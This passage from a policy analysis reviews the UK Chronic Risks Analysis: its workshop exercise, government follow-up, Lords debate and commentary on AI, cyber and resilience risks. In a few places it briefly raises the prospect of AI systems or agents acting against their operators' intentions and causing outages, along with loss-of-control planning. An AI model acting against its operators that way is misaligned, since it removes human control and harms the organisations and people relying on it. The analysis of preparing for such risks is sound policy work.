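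The government is also considering changes to the regime under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. These could include a way to identify and report near misses, so that other organisations can learn from them before anyone is harmed. Narayan confirmed that the AI Security Institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and promised to explore how British hardware expertise could help verify developers' claims about their systems. Patrick Vallance, who argued for longer-term risk assessment when he was Chief Scientific Adviser, now chairs the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which leads the wider work.

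Some of this is already happening. In two pilots, government teams used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 code repositories in 18 departments. This protects against cyber attacks, whether people or AI systems launch them. The measures aimed specifically at loss of control are at an earlier stage, and in October they were mainly plans and proposals.

It would be unfair to judge a document from July 2025 by what ministers knew in October 2026. The UK Government described the CRA as a snapshot for general planners, and four pages cannot cover everything about AI. Most of those planners can do little about the design of frontier models, but they can train staff to recognise a deepfake. There is also an argument for concentrating on present harms. In the 2023 paper, GO-Science warned that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones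 would be inefficient, and said that work on today's risks would also help with some future ones.

These points justify covering the subject briefly, but not leaving it out. The CRA lists other speculative ideas among its longer-term uncertainties, such as people making bioengineered products at home with fermentation kits. It could easily have included one bullet point on AI systems acting against their operators' intentions.

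It would also have been useful to ordinary organisations, which use agents too. In the CRA's example workshop scenario, criminals attack with AI-designed ransomware while firms struggle to hire enough security staff. A hospital or water company that relies on AI agents should also rehearse an outage caused by one of its own agents, but nothing in the AI assessment would prompt it to.

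## How the analysis has been used and received

### The workshop exercise

The UK Government designed the CRA's workshop for practitioners, businesses and academics, and based it on the Futures Toolkit, a GO-Science collection of planning techniques. Officials recommend a mixed group of experts from across the organisation and several sessions. There are five steps:

1. Choose several chronic risks, and note the vulnerabilities, possible futures and links to other risks in each assessment.
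2. Write short scenarios in which these risks combine to affect the organisation, and keep the most challenging one.
3. Work out how that scenario might develop, from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond.
4. Devise responses under five headings: mitigate, adapt, exploit, continue and terminate.
5. Choose the three most important responses, and plan their cost, their delivery and a way to measure success.

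The CRA's own example combines AI, cyber threats and skills shortages. AI-designed ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until it pays, makes attacks more frequent and more severe. Firms try to hire more security staff, but too few people have the skills, so many firms stay vulnerable. A group could find most of this in the assessments. The skills assessment links a lack of technical workers to weak cyber security, and reports that 60% of employers had trained staff in the past year, down from 65–66% between 2011 and 2017. It also suggests that global technology firms may outbid everyone else for the best people.

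The published example stops after the second step. For the third, officials suggest a "futures wheel", a diagram in which each ring contains the consequences of the ring inside it. Suppose a district council continues the example. In the first ring, two to three years ahead, the council might lose its security staff to better-paid jobs. In the second, at three to five years, the council and its neighbours outsource their security. In the third, at five to 20 years, one supplier protects hundreds of councils, and a single attack on it stops housing benefit payments in all of them. In this scenario, a recruitment problem leads to the concentration of risk that the CRA covers under global technology companies.

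Its responses in the fourth step might look like this:

| Heading | What the group should look for | The council's response |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigate | Changes now that reduce the impact | Keep offline copies of essential data |
| Adapt | Changes that help it cope with the impact | Rehearse paying benefits without the main IT system |
| Exploit | Things to take advantage of | Use AI to find weaknesses in its own software |
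| Continue | Things to keep doing regardless | Train staff to recognise fraudulent emails |
| Terminate | Things to begin closing down | Retire software that its maker no longer updates |

Most of these measures would be worth taking even if AI-designed ransomware never became common, because ordinary ransomware does the same damage. This is the best argument for an exercise that sets likelihood aside. Officials tell groups to look beyond what seems likely and to start with a session in which nobody rejects an idea as improbable. They also suggest asking about benefits when a discussion becomes too dystopian and about drawbacks when it becomes too utopian.

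The lack of likelihoods becomes a problem in the fifth step, when the group has to choose three responses. Offline backups are cheap and useful in many scenarios, so they will probably be chosen anyway. But if the council is considering spending a large part of its budget on its own security team, the exercise can only show why it might want one.

Officials also advise repeating the exercise with different combinations of risks. The 25 published assessments make 2,300 possible sets of three, so an organisation that runs the exercise four times will see very few of them. It can choose the risks deliberately to save time, but will then tend to choose those it already worries about, which random selection is meant to prevent.

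Timescale is a further difficulty for AI. Ed de Minckwitz, a former chief of staff to the deputy prime minister, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee on 9 July 2026 that the "time to exploit", roughly how long attackers take to use a newly discovered weakness, had fallen from nine months in 2022 to nine hours (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He now works for ServiceNow, which sells risk and AI governance systems. If he is even roughly right, a group that wrote the ransomware scenario in 2025 should already have rewritten it.

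### What the government promised and what it reports

In the Resilience Action Plan of July 2025, the Cabinet Office committed to publishing a version of the internal, classified CRA, including guidance on how to use it, and developing further guidance for using it in local risk assessment. It published the CRA the same day, with the workshop as guidance, so only the local guidance required more work.

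That third commitment could matter a good deal. Local Resilience Forums, the partnerships in which councils, emergency services and other bodies plan for emergencies, already receive the NSRA with guidance on applying it to their areas. The CRA's workshop is for a single organisation, but a forum has dozens of members with different responsibilities. A forum would need to know, for example, which of the 26 risks to add to its local register and who should monitor them.

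A year later, in its July 2026 progress report, the Cabinet Office recorded the publication of the CRA but did not mention the local guidance. Officials may have given it to the forums directly, or they may still be writing it. The report did describe a programme that assesses how well forums could respond to cyber attacks, floods, animal disease and other emergencies, but all the capabilities it listed are for acute risks.

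The progress report has no figures on how many organisations have used the CRA or run the workshop. The CRA refers to tailored versions for policy makers, so government may use it more than outsiders can see.

The government has done further work on biodiversity loss, another of the 26 risks. It published a separate assessment of how ecosystem collapse could threaten national security, then commissioned a three-year research programme on indicators and early warning systems. The Cabinet Office does not describe either as a result of the CRA. The government was reluctant to publish the assessment in full. In a Lords debate on 9 July 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Defence Readiness Bill*, a peer complained that ministers had released only a redacted 14-page version of what appears to be the same document after repeated freedom of information requests. She said the environment minister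 Mary Creagh had told MPs the day before that this version should provide enough information.

The same progress report contains less on AI. After a few sentences on the risks, the Cabinet Office wrote that it continued "to explore the challenges these evolving risks could present". It then referred readers to the CRA for a fuller account, although GO-Science had published its much more up-to-date AI scenarios a month earlier. The plans for incidents involving AI agents came three months later, in a separate announcement.

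### Comment on the analysis itself

Lord Harris of Haringey, who chairs the independent National Preparedness Commission, opened the July debate. He argued that the government should widen its promised defence readiness bill into a national resilience bill covering both the acute risks in the register and the "slow-burn threats" in the CRA. According to Westminster Brief, he proposed a legal duty on departments, councils and large businesses to build their resilience, with annual reports to Parliament and an independent monitoring body modelled on the Climate Change Committee.

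Harris treated the CRA as a list of subjects that the law should cover, and did not discuss the quality of its assessments. Such a law would give the CRA much more force than it has now as guidance. The monitoring body would have little to measure for AI, though, because the CRA's AI assessment contains no target and names no department as responsible for the risk as a whole. The Climate Change Committee, by contrast, can compare the country's emissions with legal limits.

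Later in the debate, Baroness Wheatcroft said of the National Risk Register that in business she had often seen people assume they had dealt with a risk once it was on a register. Her point applies at least as well to the CRA, which, unlike the register, does not have a lead department planning for each of its risks.

The government has partly addressed the question of legislation by reviewing the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main law on emergency preparedness. The review should report in March 2027. But the Cabinet Office describes the Act as a framework for emergencies and says only that the review will look for "targeted changes", which would fall short of a duty to prepare for chronic risks.

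Trade unions welcomed the CRA in a motion on resilience at the Trades Union Congress in 2025. Prospect, which represents scientists and engineers, proposed the motion, and the FDA, the union for senior civil servants, added the clause welcoming the publication of the CRA and its guidance. The clause singles out climate change, and nothing in the TUC's *Motion 31 UK resilience* (2025) refers to AI. The motion is mainly about money and staff. It says that budget cuts and a long failure to invest in skilled workers have made the country's risks worse, and it calls for longer-term research funding. Both unions have members whose jobs depend on such funding, but the argument is reasonable. Pat McFadden had made a similar point in his foreword to the CRA, writing that years of underinvestment in public services had worsened the effects of Covid-19.

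BAE Systems, a defence company that also sells cyber security, published an article on 11 September 2025 about what the CRA meant for its customers. The article, *Chronic risk in a digital age* (2025), calls the analysis "stark but valuable" and presents it as a reason to rethink resilience strategies. BAE Systems benefits when the government describes cyber threats as enduring, so its praise is weak evidence that the CRA is good. The article does show that at least one large company thought the CRA worth bringing to its customers' attention.

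The Centre for Long-Term Resilience got only part of what it asked for in its comments on the Resilience Framework. The CRA is a separate document and includes a workshop covering the next 20 years, but it gives extreme risks from AI little of the prominence the Centre wanted.

### The wider debate on resilience

Much of the other commentary in 2026 was about British resilience in general, but it still helps in judging the CRA because the critics often wanted things the CRA was supposed to provide.

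The National Preparedness Commission told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's inquiry that resilience should be "the fundamental organising principle of all government activity", as quoted in Verian's *National Resilience* (2026). Sian Jones of the National Audit Office, who also gave evidence, divided the country's risks into acute shocks and chronic risks such as climate change, biodiversity and borders. The government's auditors therefore use its terms, though they may not have taken them from the CRA.

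The Hazards Forum (2026), which brings together engineers and safety specialists, objected in written evidence to the division between short-term and long-term risks. It called this "a false separation" because decisions made under short-term pressure can gradually remove the spare capacity that protects against rare disasters. For example, a company that cuts backup systems to save money this year makes itself more fragile for decades. The duty on risk owners to consider chronic risks only partly meets this objection, because it does not cover how everyday decisions create those risks.

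The forum's AI example is less convincing. The forum cites the Texas winter storm of 2021 as a case in which AI-managed grid systems made extreme weather worse, but offers no evidence for this. American regulators mainly blamed frozen equipment and fuel shortages.

The forum's advice to concentrate on consequences is more useful for anyone planning around AI. Nobody can list every event that might start a disaster in a complex system, so planners should ask whether they could limit the damage once a disaster was under way. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser who now advises companies in crisis, made a similar point to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee. He said that businesses dismiss specific threats as unlikely, but start to think about resilience when he tells them they must keep their service running whatever happens. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former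 security minister, disagreed, saying that people need a reason before they will act.

The CRA's workshop is closer to her view, because it starts with the risks. An organisation could easily combine the two approaches. The council in the earlier example might begin by deciding that housing benefit must never stop for more than three days, then use the CRA's scenarios to look for what could stop it for longer. It could discover that it had no other way of paying people without knowing how likely AI-designed ransomware was.

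Neville-Jones also complained that the country has no agreed definition of a "whole-of-society" approach to resilience. The CRA depends on this idea, and ends its discussion of AI and engineering biology by calling for a whole-of-society conversation about how to use and regulate them. The government has since planned a "National Conversation", with public events around the country. According to the Cabinet Office, these will cover current threats, future trends and the case for spending more on defence. It does not mention AI regulation among the topics.

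The House of Lords National Resilience Committee published its own conclusions in *Are we ready?* on 16 November 2026. The report's passage on chronic and acute risks takes up less than a page. The committee's main complaint is that current plans are largely out of date because they prepare for one emergency at a time, not for several that happen together or trigger each other. The committee also quotes the head of MI5, the domestic security service, who said that AI was "supercharging" risks ranging from cyber attacks to the development of biological weapons.

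The CRA's impact maps and workshop were designed to explore something close to emergencies that trigger each other, so the government had at least a method for thinking about them 16 months before the committee reported. The committee's criticism suggests that the government's plans did not reflect this thinking. The committee recommended a Cabinet minister solely responsible for resilience and a single national strategy with measurable objectives, according to the UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026). It also wanted a legal basis and stable funding for Local Resilience Forums, which would make it easier for them to take on long-term risks as well as emergencies.

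The Cabinet Office had already reported in July that it was reviewing the NSRA's method, partly to consider several scenarios for each risk, and would apply the results from 2027. It was also about to give the first officials access to a digital version that makes it easier to see the effects of risks that occur at the same time. Both changes should help with combined emergencies, but they apply to the assessment of acute rather than chronic risks.

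The committee also recommended that the government build emerging threats into risk assessments, plans and exercises as it identifies them, and not treat them as distant or hypothetical (Huw Williams, *Are we ready?*, 2026). Williams writes for SAMI Consulting, a futures consultancy that has worked with the Cabinet Office on scenarios involving interconnected risks, so his firm could gain from more of this work. Applied to AI, the recommendation would mean adding loss of control to the CRA or the register now that ministers are planning for it, without waiting for a new edition, which could come as late as 2029.
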